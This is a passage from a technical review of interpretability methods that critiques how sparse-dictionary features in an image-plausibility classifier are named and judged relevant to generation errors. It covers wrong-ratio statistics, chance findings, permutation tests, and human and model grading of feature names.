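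A variant of the *Sparse CLIP* approach could work for the plausibility dictionary, because the dictionary's encoder takes inputs from the same 768-dimensional space that CLIP uses for text. The variant would have to correct for CLIP's text and image embeddings lying in somewhat different regions of that space. *Discover-then-Name* is harder to adapt, since the transcoder's decoder vectors aren't in CLIP's embedding space.

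Word matching takes little compute and involves no leading questions. But a list of ordinary words doesn't include "hand with six fingers", and adding such phrases means listing the error types in advance. Even with those phrases, CLIP is poor at matching counts to text. A feature for malformed hands would probably be labelled "hand", so this method is better at naming a feature's theme than its error.

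*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five naming methods on 200 neurons from two image classifiers. People judged whether each picture in a sample showed the named concept. The researchers chose the sample so that they could estimate the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation over the whole dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that the concept's presence predicts the activation perfectly.

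| Method | How it finds a name | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits concepts from a list to the whole range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches words through CLIP | 0.160 |
| MAIA | an agent runs experiments | 0.125 |
| INVERT | matches labels from the dataset | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | a language model summarises top pictures | 0.120 |

The two best methods choose names from fixed lists. Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods did worse partly because they focus on the strongest activations and so give overly specific names. All the correlations are low, although rating mistakes probably reduced them. The researchers expect language models to do better on sparse features than on neurons, because a sparse feature is more likely to respond to a single concept. Current models might also do better than the 2024 models used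 in the test.

### Agents that test their own names

MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a multimodal model with tools for viewing the pictures that most activate a neuron, generating and editing pictures, and measuring how strongly each one activates the neuron. It proposes a name, tests it and revises it. A successor, SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can write more flexible experiments and compare their results. *AnyBottle* (2026) applies MAIA to sparse features and prompts it for a final label after 25 rounds.

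This approach would suit feature 104 well. An agent could generate a tennis player with a normal hand, edit the hand to add a finger, and compare the feature's activation on the two images, then do the same with a cook in a kitchen. For feature 648, it could turn a photograph into a watercolour without changing the anatomy.

The agent's tools are themselves image generators, so a request for a normal hand may produce a malformed one, and an edit to a finger may also change the lighting. Somebody would have to check at least a sample of the test pictures, or the agent could mistake its generator's errors for evidence about the feature.

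Cost is a smaller concern. In Oikarinen and colleagues' study, MAIA cost about $65 for 100 neurons of one classifier and $116 for 100 of the other. At those prices, naming all 2,048 plausibility features would cost between $1,300 and $2,400.

### Experts, an agent and the standard tool

More investigation may not lead to better names, or at least to better scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this on features of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their baseline was Delphi, a widely used tool that shows a language model texts on which a feature is active and asks it to explain the feature. They judged 19 of 50 Delphi explanations inadequate. Seven had the wrong scope, seven missed that the feature was about the model's next word, two were false and three were hard to read.

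To fix these problems, they built an agent that could test hypotheses, look at weaker activations and steer the model. They also asked interpretability experts to explain features by hand. A language model then used each explanation to predict which texts activate the feature, a test called detection. The average in the table also includes two other measures.

| Source of the explanation | Detection | Average of three measures |
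|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne summarise this as 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but these figures come from both columns. By average score, the experts are about 16 points behind Delphi instead of 26, though they still come last. They had the best score on only one of the 27 features.

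Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that feature quality limits the scores, regardless of the explanation method. If a feature combines several concepts, or has lost part of its concept to another feature, no short explanation will predict its activations well. They found that the weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, were much noisier than the strongest ones.

But much of the gap between the experts' scores and Delphi's may come from the scoring method rather than from how well the explanations describe the features. For one feature, an expert wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the expert explanations more accurate and think their qualifications made the scoring model less reliable.

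The variation in scores between features is somewhat better evidence. The best explanation from any source averaged 91.6% for features with more than half of their activation on a single word or word fragment, compared with 76.7% for features where no word or fragment accounted for more than a tenth of the activation. However, each group had only five features, and a feature for a single word is easier to score.

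On one feature, the agent made 45 attempts to rephrase its explanation without investigating further, and gained 2 points. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi.

If feature quality limits naming for images as well, better prompts will only help up to a point. Feature A in the tennis example responds strongly to tennis and weakly to malformed hands. The name "tennis" omits the hands, and "tennis players with distorted anatomies" describes only a minority of the feature's pictures, so an accurate name would have to be longer than the ones in the paper.

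## Does a feature concern errors?

A developer can't tell from a name like "Tennis Related Activities" whether a feature concerns physical errors. Tang and colleagues therefore measure relevance in two ways, one based on the human annotations and the other on the multimodal model's descriptions.

### Two measures and their results

Let $f_i(x)$ be the activation of feature $i$ on picture $x$, and let $\theta$ be the threshold above which the feature counts as active. The wrong ratio is the share of activating pictures that have the annotation "error":

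$$M_i = \frac{\left|\{x : f_i(x) > \theta \ \text{and}\ x\ \text{is an error}\}\right|}{\left|\{x : f_i(x) > \theta\}\right|}.$$

A feature that is active on 200 pictures, 192 of which contain errors, has a wrong ratio of 96%. Tang and colleagues call a feature relevant if its wrong ratio is at least 95%. Population-based relevance is the share of features in the dictionary that are relevant.

Description-based relevance is the share of features whose description a multimodal model judges relevant to physical errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both writes and judges the descriptions. The paper's formula includes only the first naming prompt, which produces a theme. A theme such as "Tennis Related Activities" isn't about errors, so hardly any feature could pass if only the theme were judged. But the accompanying text refers to the full two-stage procedure, so the judged description presumably includes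 the error explanation too.

| Relevance | SAE | Transcoder | Matryoshka SAE | Matryoshka transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based | 6.54% | 12.74% | 9.88% | 16.00% |
| Description-based | 6.01% | 11.52% | 5.66% | 13.04% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 17.52% instead of 13.04%. Tang and colleagues repeat 13.04% on their 2026 poster, so that is probably correct. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, 16.00% is about 328 features and 13.04% is 267.

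Replacing an SAE with a transcoder raises population-based relevance by about 6 percentage points, with or without nesting. This fits the argument that predicting the classifier's hidden layer favours features related to errors. Nesting adds about 3 points, but its benefit is less clear because it slightly lowers the description-based score for SAEs. Dictionary size alone can change population-based relevance by more than 5 points, so the comparison is fair only if all four dictionaries are the same size.

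The SAE figures also provide a baseline. Assuming that the SAEs reconstruct CLIP embeddings, their training doesn't use the human annotations, yet the Matryoshka SAE reaches 62% of the Matryoshka transcoder's score. The SAE's relevant features must reflect things that CLIP already represents and that tend to occur with errors, such as subjects that generators draw badly, or perhaps some of the errors themselves. If the transcoder has as many features of this kind, only about 125 of its 328 relevant features come from the classifier.

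### Most of the annotated pictures contain errors

How hard it is to reach 95% depends on the pictures used for the test. Suppose a feature is active on a share $a$ of the error pictures and a share $b$ of the plausible ones. With $E$ error pictures and $P$ plausible ones,

$$M = \frac{aE}{aE + bP}, \qquad \text{so } M \ge 0.95 \text{ exactly when } \frac{a}{b} \ge 19\,\frac{P}{E}.$$

The ratio $a/b$ describes how strongly the feature favours errors. The rest of the condition depends only on the mix of pictures.

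| Test pictures | Base rate | $a/b$ needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The 3,410 annotated generated pictures | 74.0% | 6.7 |
| Equal numbers of errors and plausible pictures | 50.0% | 19 |
| The generated pictures plus 5,000 photographs | 30.0% | 44 |

For example, a feature active on 40% of errors and 5% of plausible pictures has a wrong ratio of 95.8% on the first set and 88.9% on the second. It would count as relevant on the first set but not on the second, although the feature itself is unchanged. Reporting $a$ and $b$ themselves would be better.

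The wrong ratio also ignores how many errors a feature misses. A feature active on 30 of the 2,522 error pictures and no others has a perfect wrong ratio, but it catches only 1.2% of the errors. It has high precision (the share of its detections that are right) but low recall (the share of all errors that it finds). *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses a precision score to train features that belong to known classes, because a recall score would push every picture to activate all of its class's features. Low recall isn't a fault in a feature for floating cups, since most errors are of other kinds, but a developer would want to know about it.

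### The two clusters

Tang and colleagues justify the 95% threshold with a pattern they call the feature relevance bottleneck. For every dictionary size they tested, wrong ratios cluster between 70% and 80% and again above 95%. They interpret the gap as a natural boundary between features that merely correlate with errors and features that respond to them.

If the wrong ratios come from the 3,410 annotated generated pictures, features in the lower cluster may not even correlate with errors. The base rate in that set is 74.0%, so a feature that ignores errors completely should have a wrong ratio of about 74%. With at most 256 of 2,048 features active per picture, a feature is active on up to 426 of these pictures on average. For an indifferent feature active on 426 pictures, the standard deviation of the wrong ratio is

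$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{426}} = 2.1 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the ratio would fall between 70% and 78% about 95% of the time. That is almost exactly where the lower cluster is.

However, it isn't clear which pictures the paper used. It mentions "a large corpus" of pictures from different generators with diverse captions but doesn't say who annotated them. If the set also included the photographs, the overall base rate would be 30%, but a feature that was active on generated pictures in general and never on photographs would still have a wrong ratio of 74%. The lower cluster could then consist of features that detect whether a picture was generated. If a classifier labelled a larger collection, the base rate is unknown and the measure would be partly circular, because features that influence the classifier's output would tend to match its labels.

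The average wrong ratio of 67% to 70% only roughly matches the 74% base rate. Since 12% to 17% of the features are above 95%, the others must average between 60% and 67%. Perhaps many features favour plausible pictures, or the base rate was somewhat lower than 74%. Assigning a ratio of zero to features that never activate would also lower the average a little.

A feature that favours plausible pictures can be as informative as one that favours errors. For instance, the classifier might represent well-formed hands instead of malformed ones. Such a feature could have a wrong ratio of 10%, and both relevance measures would probably miss it.

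### Reaching 95% by chance

Features in the upper cluster need a different explanation, because an indifferent feature practically never reaches 95% when it is active on hundreds of pictures, though it easily can when it is active on only a few. In the table, each activating picture is modeled as an independent draw with a 74% chance of being an error. The last column shows how many of 2,048 indifferent features would reach 95% if they all had that row's number of activating pictures.

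| Activating pictures | Errors needed | Probability | Expected features out of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 22% | 454 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.9% | 101 |
| 20 | 19 | 1.9% | 40 |
| 40 | 38 | 0.07% | 1 |
| 100 | 95 | less than 0.0001% | 0 |

Small counts can also produce a gap below the threshold. With five activating pictures, the wrong ratio can be 60%, 80% or 100%, but nothing in between. An indifferent feature has a 39% chance of getting 80% and a 22% chance of getting 100%. A histogram of many such features would have peaks at 80% and 100% with an empty space between them, which looks a lot like a natural boundary.

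Chance probably doesn't explain most of the 16%, though. For that, the typical feature would have to be active on only about six pictures, since $0.74^6$ is 16.4%. Each picture can have up to 256 active features, so the average feature is probably active on far more than six pictures. But many features could be rarely active even if the average is high, and a high $\theta$ would reduce all the counts. The paper doesn't give $\theta$ or the number of activating pictures for each feature.

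The pictures may also not be independent. Tang and colleagues built the LanSE collection by giving captions from existing datasets to several generators, so the annotated set may contain several versions of the same scene. Suppose a feature is active on 24 pictures made from only three captions, and versions of the same scene tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where they always are, the 24 pictures amount to three independent observations, and a feature unrelated to errors would have a 41% chance of reaching 100%.

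Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) use a measure similar to the wrong ratio in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their tool, SAEfarer, can rank a text classifier's features by the share of activating texts that the classifier gets wrong. It displays this error rate next to how often the feature is active in the whole dataset, so a user can see when a high rate comes from only a few texts. A list of image features should also show this frequency.

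### Removing the lucky features

The simplest remedy is to require at least 40 activating pictures for each feature. Only about one feature would then pass by chance, even if all 2,048 were unrelated to errors. However, a feature for a rare error may never reach that minimum, so annotating more pictures of rare errors would be better than permanently excluding such features.

A second remedy is to keep the dictionary and its activations fixed, randomly reassign the 2,522 "error" and 888 "plausible" annotations among the 3,410 pictures, and recalculate every wrong ratio. The average number of features with a ratio above 95% over, say, 1,000 shuffles is the number to expect from chance, given how often each feature is really active. Plotting the shuffled ratios would also show whether the two clusters appear without any link between features and errors. Unlike the control that retrains the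 classifier on shuffled annotations, this takes minutes and no GPU.

Each feature also gets a p-value from the shuffles. With $S$ shuffles,

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles in which the wrong ratio is at least } M_i}{1 + S}.$$

Even if none of the dictionary's 2,048 features concerned errors, about 100 could have p-values below 0.05 by chance. In a well-known 2009 demonstration of this problem, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, reproduces the effect with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some of its activations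 still correlated significantly with whether film reviews were positive or negative.

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of features, which lowers the limit to 0.000024. At a 74% base rate, a feature that activates only on error pictures would need at least 36 of them to pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and controls the expected share of false findings among the features that pass.

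A significant result shows that the feature activates preferentially on errors, but it doesn't show that the true wrong ratio is 95%. If the true ratio is 90%, there is still a 35% chance that ten activating pictures will all be implausible. To be 95% confident that the true ratio is at least 95%, one needs 59 activating pictures, all of them implausible.

The third remedy is to use held-out pictures, because selecting the features with the highest wrong ratios exaggerates those ratios. If 40 indifferent features pass on one set of pictures by luck, their average ratio on a new set will be about 74%. Stępień and colleagues did a similar check. They assigned ImageNet classes to features during training and found that these assignments agreed closely with ones estimated from held-out pictures. Their features also come from ViT-L/14 embeddings.

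For the plausibility dictionary, the held-out pictures have to be new to the classifier as well. The classifier may have memorised some annotations, and features that predict its hidden layer could then match those annotations very well. Shuffling the annotations after training wouldn't reveal this, because such features would fit the true annotations and not the shuffled ones. One could split the pictures into five parts, train on four, calculate relevance on the fifth, and repeat this for each part. At the training times that Tang and colleagues report, this would take about ten hours on one GPU.

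Passing all these tests would still not prove that training the dictionary mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. The random encoders of Korznikov and colleagues would make a suitable comparison. They drew some random directions uniformly and others to match how real activations vary together. The second kind is a harder baseline because its directions follow real differences between inputs. One could draw 2,048 such directions in the space of CLIP embeddings and calculate the share with wrong ratios above 95%. If that share were 12%, for example, the Matryoshka transcoder's 16% would look much less impressive.

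Mistakes in the annotations can also make a good feature fail. If annotators overlook one error in 20, a feature that activates only on errors has an expected wrong ratio of 95% and falls below the threshold about half the time. Participants in the study by Kerrigan and colleagues had a similar problem. For some features with high error rates, they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the supposedly correct label was wrong, because the tool showed only part of each text. Pictures are easier to check. A feature that is active on 200 pictures and has a wrong ratio of 93% has only 14 exceptions, so someone could look at all of them again.

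### Feature 104 and correct tennis pictures

None of these remedies distinguishes a feature that detects an error from one that detects a subject generators draw badly. Tang and colleagues list feature 104, the tennis feature with "distorted anatomies", as an anatomy error, but a feature that detects only tennis could have the same wrong ratio.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the annotated set contains 500 tennis pictures, 480 of them with errors, and two features are active only on tennis pictures.

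| Feature | Active on the 480 errors | Active on the 20 correct pictures | Wrong ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects tennis | 432 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 96.0% |
| Detects malformed tennis players | 432 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 99.5% |

Both features pass the 95% threshold. Both would also easily pass the shuffling test, because tennis pictures contain more errors than the rest of the set, and both would pass on held-out pictures from the same generators. Their wrong ratios differ by only 3.5 points, although they behave very differently on correct pictures.

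The test for feature 104 is therefore whether it is active on correct tennis pictures. Photographs of real matches are easy to find, but the feature could be inactive on them simply because they are photographs. Correct pictures from the same generators would be better, but if only 4% of a generator's tennis pictures are correct, collecting 100 of them means annotating about 2,500. It may be quicker to repair the hands or limbs in flawed pictures with an editing tool. Each repaired picture would then differ from its original mainly in the error, although annotators would have to check that the repair worked and changed nothing else important.

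The result may fall between the two cases. Feature 104 could respond to the serving pose, with one arm stretched up and the body twisted, because generators often get that pose wrong. It would then be less active on a correct picture of players shaking hands at the net but fully active on a correct picture of a serve. So the correct pictures should show the same poses as the flawed ones.

One could also test the whole dictionary for subject shortcuts by shuffling the annotations only among pictures of the same subject, grouped by caption, rather than across all the pictures. For the tennis detector in the table, shuffling within the tennis group leaves the wrong ratio at about 96%, so its real score is no better than chance would give. The second feature's 99.5% would also drop to about 96%, which shows that its score depends on which tennis pictures contain errors. This test doesn't work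 for subjects where every annotated picture is an error, unless somebody finds or makes correct ones.

The naming prompt rightly includes a warning that an error feature should not activate on any correct picture. But a wrong ratio of 95% nearly guarantees this only if the dataset contains enough correct pictures of the same subject.

A developer can still use a tennis detector to learn that tennis pictures tend to go wrong and are worth checking. But the detector can't show what is wrong with a particular picture, and it will stay active when a better generator draws the players correctly.

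### The descriptions are not independent evidence

For description-based relevance, a model looks at the pictures and decides whether they share an error, but its answer isn't independent of the proportion of pictures that contain errors. In the full version of the second naming prompt, Tang and colleagues give the model this proportion, say that usually only proportions above 0.95 indicate a clear failure mode, and tell it to answer "No common errors" if the proportion doesn't suggest one.

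A model that follows these instructions will describe errors mainly for features with a high wrong ratio, whatever the pictures show. So when both measures rank transcoders above SAEs, the second result partly repeats the first. The prompt probably also makes the model more likely to report an error when that ratio is high. A model told that 19 of 20 tennis pictures contain physical errors can make a good guess, such as "distorted anatomies", without looking closely at them.

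For all four dictionaries, the description-based figure is lower than the population-based one, as would be expected if the model first applied the 95% rule and then rejected some of the remaining features. If every feature with a relevant description also had a wrong ratio of at least 95%, the model accepted 92% of the features that met this threshold for the SAE, 90% for the transcoder, 82% for the Matryoshka transcoder and only 57% for the Matryoshka SAE. On this reading, nesting produced more features with high wrong ratios, but a larger share of them had no error that the model could describe. The 17.52% in the paper's text wouldn't fit this reading, because it would mean that at least 31 features had relevant descriptions without reaching the threshold.

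The second measure could easily be made more independent by removing the proportion and the 0.95 rule from the prompt, naming all the features again, and having a different model or a person judge the descriptions without seeing the wrong ratios. Giving the model false proportions would also show how much they influence its answers. If the model describes a common error when the prompt gives the proportion of pictures with errors as 98%, but not when it gives 74% for the same pictures, its answer depends on the number and not on the pictures.

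### Measuring a feature's effect on the verdict

Both measures describe the pictures that activate a feature, but neither tests whether the classifier uses the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly notes that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can find information that the network contains but doesn't use. Stępień and colleagues cite work showing that a feature's meaning depends on its effect on the output as well as on the inputs that activate it.

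For a transcoder feature, this effect equals the activation $z_i$ times the fixed weight $w_2 \cdot d_i$ described earlier. Using this effect to measure relevance is a proposal. Tang and colleagues did not do this, and nobody seems to have tried it on this dictionary.

If the classifier ends like the one that Tang and colleagues describe in the LanSE paper, the score $s$ that it turns into a probability is linear in the hidden layer $h_1$. With $r$ for the part of $h_1$ that the transcoder fails to predict, the score is

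$$s = \sum_i z_i\,(w_2 \cdot d_i) + w_2 \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_2 + w_2 \cdot r.$$

If a higher score means "error", a positive effect pushes the verdict towards "error" and a negative one towards "plausible". The score is the log-odds of an error, so an effect of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. To rank features, one could average each feature's effect over the pictures on which it is active.

Here is an invented example for the picture of the tennis player, in which the biases add 0.5 and the transcoder's prediction is perfect.

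| Feature | $z_i$ | $w_2 \cdot d_i$ | Effect | Probability of "error" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 85% |
| Malformed hand | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 79% |
| Evening light | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 92% |

The total score is 2.53, which corresponds to a 93% probability of an error. Evening light has the highest activation but almost no effect. If its wrong ratio were above 95%, its small effect would be a good reason to suspect that the ratio was due to luck or to a subject that the classifier ignores.

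The measure requires no annotations, so the base rate and the number of activating pictures don't distort it in the same way. It can also reveal shortcuts that don't show up in the wrong ratio. A feature that is active on every generated picture has a wrong ratio of 74% on the annotated set and so seems unrelated to errors, but it may have a large effect on the verdict. If many features in the lower cluster had large positive effects, the classifier would probably be relying on signs that a picture was generated. Features for well-formed hands would also stand out, because their effects would be negative.

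An SAE on the CLIP embedding has no such fixed weights, because its decoder columns pass through the classifier's first layer and the ReLU before reaching the score.

But a feature that detects a subject rather than an error can also have a large effect, like the tennis feature in the table. The effects also depend on how the transcoder divides up the hidden layer. For example, two features that are always active together may have effects of +3 and −2.5, so each looks important even though together they add only 0.5. The part of the hidden layer that the transcoder fails to predict can matter too, since a small error in $h_1$ may lie mostly along $w_2$. Before relying on the individual effects, one should check that the classifier gives nearly the same verdicts with the transcoder's prediction as with the real hidden layer.

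Combining the effects with pairs of flawed and repaired pictures would answer more than either can alone. For one pair, let $\Delta$ stand for the value on the flawed picture minus the value on the repaired one. The biases cancel, and the change in the score is

$$\Delta s = \sum_i \Delta z_i\,(w_2 \cdot d_i) + w_2 \cdot \Delta r.$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the change in score. If repairing the hand lowers the score by 1.5 and the malformed-hand feature accounts for 1.2 of that, that is good evidence that the feature responds to the error and that the classifier uses the feature. The tennis feature would contribute almost nothing, because both pictures show tennis. If the score barely changes, either the embedding has lost the information about the error or the classifier has not learned to use it. The 119 edited pairs in *SalArt-VQA* would be enough for a first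 attempt on body errors, but floating cups and garbled signs would need new pairs.

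## Is the feature's name true?

Even a feature that responds to errors and influences the verdict can have the wrong name. If feature 104 is named "tennis" but responds to malformed bodies in any setting, a developer who relies on the name will look for tennis pictures and miss most of the problem.

### LanSE's human test

The LanSE paper has the largest test of this pipeline's names. Four annotators each judged whether a feature's name matched a picture that activates the feature, for 2,790 such pairs. They accepted 93.2% of the pairs, with rates from 86.0% to 99.9% across categories of feature. Multimodal models judged the same pairs and accepted 90.4%.

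The 93.2% applies only to names that had already passed LanSE's 80% accuracy filter, so it doesn't measure how often a multimodal model names a feature correctly. It is also weak evidence about any particular name. If all four annotators judged the same pairs, the test covered at most 53% of LanSE's 5,309 features, and that assumes only one picture per feature.

The annotators agreed 85.93% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance because they accepted 93.2% of the pairs. If four people each accepted a random 93.2% of the pairs, any two of them would agree on 87.3% and all four on 75.5%. The paper doesn't define its agreement figure, but it is probably the share of pairs on which all four annotators agreed, because the average agreement between two annotators couldn't be below 86.4% at that acceptance rate. If so, the annotators agreed moderately more often than they would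 by chance.

Tang and colleagues call the four annotators independent, but five of the six annotators named in the acknowledgements are also authors. If the four came from those six, at least three were authors. They may have judged fairly, but they knew which result would support the paper, and the task left a lot of room to judge generously.

A test with two radiologists gave a lower figure, 74% agreement. Tang and colleagues built a version of LanSE for chest X-rays, with 899 named features, and showed the radiologists randomly selected pairs of names and X-rays. A name like "evidence of bibasilar atelectasis" (collapsed tissue at the base of both lungs) is specific enough that a radiologist can tell when it is wrong. Tang and colleagues say a likely cause of disagreement is that collapsed tissue and fluid in the lungs can look alike on an X-ray, so a single feature may respond to both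 while its name covers only one. The same could happen with a feature that responds to malformed hands and malformed feet.

### A name that fits almost everything

One of LanSE's features is named "Everyday objects and scenes depicted in the images". It was active on a picture that DALL·E 3 made for the prompt "A girl in a gray shirt is throwing her hands up". The name probably fits that picture, but it also fits most other pictures.

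The annotators couldn't discover this, because they saw only pictures that activate the feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature is active on 1,000 of 10,000 pictures, and that its name is true of 95% of those and 90% of the other 9,000. It would score 95% in LanSE's test. But someone who used the name to predict which pictures activate the feature would be right about 95% of the active ones and only 10% of the others. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two, would be

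$$\frac{95\% + 10\%}{2} = 52.5\%,$$

and tossing a coin gives 50%.

The table compares this name with two other possible names for the feature. The last column shows recall, the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the feature.

| Name | True of activating pictures | True of other pictures | Balanced accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and scenes | 95% | 90% | 52.5% | 10.5% |
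| People outdoors | 85% | 30% | 77.5% | 23.9% |
| People with malformed hands | 70% | 2% | 84.0% | 79.5% |

LanSE's 80% filter apparently uses only the first column of percentages, so it would keep the two vague names and reject the informative one. The filter may therefore have made the remaining names vaguer overall while raising their score in the human test.

The wording of the question makes this worse. Annotators decided whether a picture "generally matches" the name, and the prompt for the multimodal grader uses the same phrase. For a picture with the prompt "A backpacker in the mountains wearing an american flag", one active feature is called "Snow sports and skiing activities in snowy mountain environments". If the picture shows a hiker on a snowy mountain, an annotator could reasonably accept that name even though nobody is skiing. Similarly, "distorted anatomy" generally matches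 a picture of a person whose hands are too small to see clearly.

The score also depends on how active a feature must be for a picture to count. Tang and colleagues found that names become more accurate as they raise this threshold. In their printed examples, the threshold is 4 for the physics features and 7 or 9 for all the others. Error names may therefore be tested more strictly than names for ordinary content, although the activations may not be on the same scale.

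### A model that grades its own names

There is no comparable figure for Matryoshka Transcoders. Tang and colleagues write that the method achieves superior feature accuracy, and they criticise LanSE for its limited accuracy, but their main results table contains only the two relevance measures. They say that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which writes the names, also assessed the names' accuracy, but they don't report the results.

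A published score would have needed a grader other than the model that wrote the names. If a model can't count fingers reliably and writes "hands with six fingers" for a feature that responds to clasped hands, it will probably make the same mistake when it checks the name. There is some reason to worry about this. In the LanSE paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same developer, was right 28.7% of the time when asked whether each of the 3,410 annotated pictures contains a physical error. Answering "no" every time would have scored 26.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may well be better, but nobody seems to have tested it on these pictures.

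A second model removes only part of the problem, since both may have learned from captions that never mention the number of fingers. It is safer to test a name against something no model can get wrong, such as the feature's activations.

### Predicting activations on new pictures

If a name is accurate, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict which new pictures activate the feature. In the paired-picture test by Gu and colleagues, text descriptions alone gave 59.0% to 74.1% accuracy across two encoders and four datasets. A name like "everyday objects and scenes" should score about 50%, because it fits both pictures.

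GPT-5.6-Terra both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. This is less of a problem than if the model graded its own work, because the feature determines the right answer. If the model repeats a mistake from its description, it loses points.

These results may be optimistic for the plausibility dictionary. Gu and colleagues left out features that were active on more than 0.1% of pictures or had more than a fifth of their activation in the background. The average feature in the plausibility dictionary may be active on up to 12.5% of pictures, and what thousands of pictures share is harder to describe than what a few dozen share.

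Chiaburu and colleagues asked for more detailed predictions. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model then wrote an explanation of a feature from the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activate it. The language model used this explanation to predict the activation in each square of ten new pictures, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. A feature's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

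Across 27 combinations of SAE design, encoder and dataset, the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Top-k SAEs, the design closest to the plausibility transcoder, scored between 0.02 and 0.16. But a low score doesn't always mean a feature is hard to name, because the captions discard information. Chiaburu and colleagues told the captioning model to focus on texture, shapes and colours, so its captions would often leave out a sixth finger.

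There is also little evidence that these scores reflect human judgment. In the user study, 16 people did the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Over 14 pictures, the correlation between the language model's scores and theirs was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model did better than the average person on both features.

Random negatives can separate "tennis" from "kitchens", but separating "tennis" from "malformed tennis players" takes near misses, and somebody has to choose them.

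Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, checked by hand a CLIP feature that seemed to represent Brazil. It was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, and inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentine flag. A feature in another encoder, DINOv2, was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Testing only on Brazilian pictures would therefore have led someone to accept the name "Brazil" for both features. Because the check used only a handful of pictures, it is better at exposing a wrong name than at confirming a right one.

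### Generating pictures from the name

CoSy, a method that Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, works in the opposite direction, starting from the name. An image generator makes pictures from the name, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these pictures with those on a control set. One measure is the probability that a random picture made from the name activates the feature more than a random control picture does, so 50% is chance. Kopf and colleagues found that naming methods differ greatly in quality. Ferrando and colleagues use much the same idea to test names made with steering.

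CoSy is good at catching names that are too vague. Pictures made from "everyday objects and scenes" should activate the feature about as often as the controls do, giving a score near 50%. CoSy is much worse at catching names that are too narrow. If a feature responds to every malformed body, pictures of malformed tennis players will activate it strongly, and the name "malformed tennis players" will get an excellent score.

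Names for error features are harder to test because the generator has to draw the error on request, and it may draw five fingers when prompted for six. A hand with six neat fingers may also look quite different from the melted hands that generators draw by accident. And if the control pictures are photographs, a feature that only recognises generated pictures will pass the test under any name.

A fairer version would use the same generator for both sets, with prompts that differ only in the error. People would have to sort the images by what each one shows, regardless of its prompt. Since people would be sorting images anyway, it may be easier to collect accidental errors, which generators already produce in large numbers.

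### Comparing features with human labels

Another option is to skip the written name and compare features with existing human labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and MSCOCO photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object. They trained SAEs on whole-image embeddings from DINOv2 and from CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in the plausibility pipeline.

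For each label, they looked for the feature whose active pictures best match the labelled ones. With $P$ for precision (here the share of activating pictures that have the label) and $R$ for recall, the match is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

which is high only when both are high. LanSE's human test measured something like $P$ and ignored $R$. With the invented numbers from the table above, "everyday objects and scenes" has $P = 95\%$ and $R = 10.5\%$, so $F_1$ is only 0.19.

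Klotz and colleagues also allowed groups of up to three features. Their method picks the best feature, sets aside the labelled pictures it covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single features. If error features behave the same way, "malformed hand" may be a fair name for three features together but too broad for each one alone.

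In one SAE, the feature that best matched the label "sports ball" seems to respond to tennis. All four of its top pictures were tennis scenes, and at least one had no visible ball. The best match for "orange upperparts" found birds with orange plumage, but in three of the four top pictures the orange was on the underside. Purple underparts are rare, and none of the four top pictures for that label showed them. The plausibility pipeline faces similar difficulties because errors in generated images are often small, depend on where something is in the picture, and can be rare.

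The number of active features also seems to matter. In dictionaries of 1,024 features trained on CLIP embeddings, Klotz and colleagues varied the limit from 8 to 128 active features. On both datasets, the match with human labels fell considerably above a limit of 32. The plausibility dictionary allows 128 active features when it has 1,024 in total, and 256 at full size. It is a transcoder with a different target, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests trying a much lower limit.

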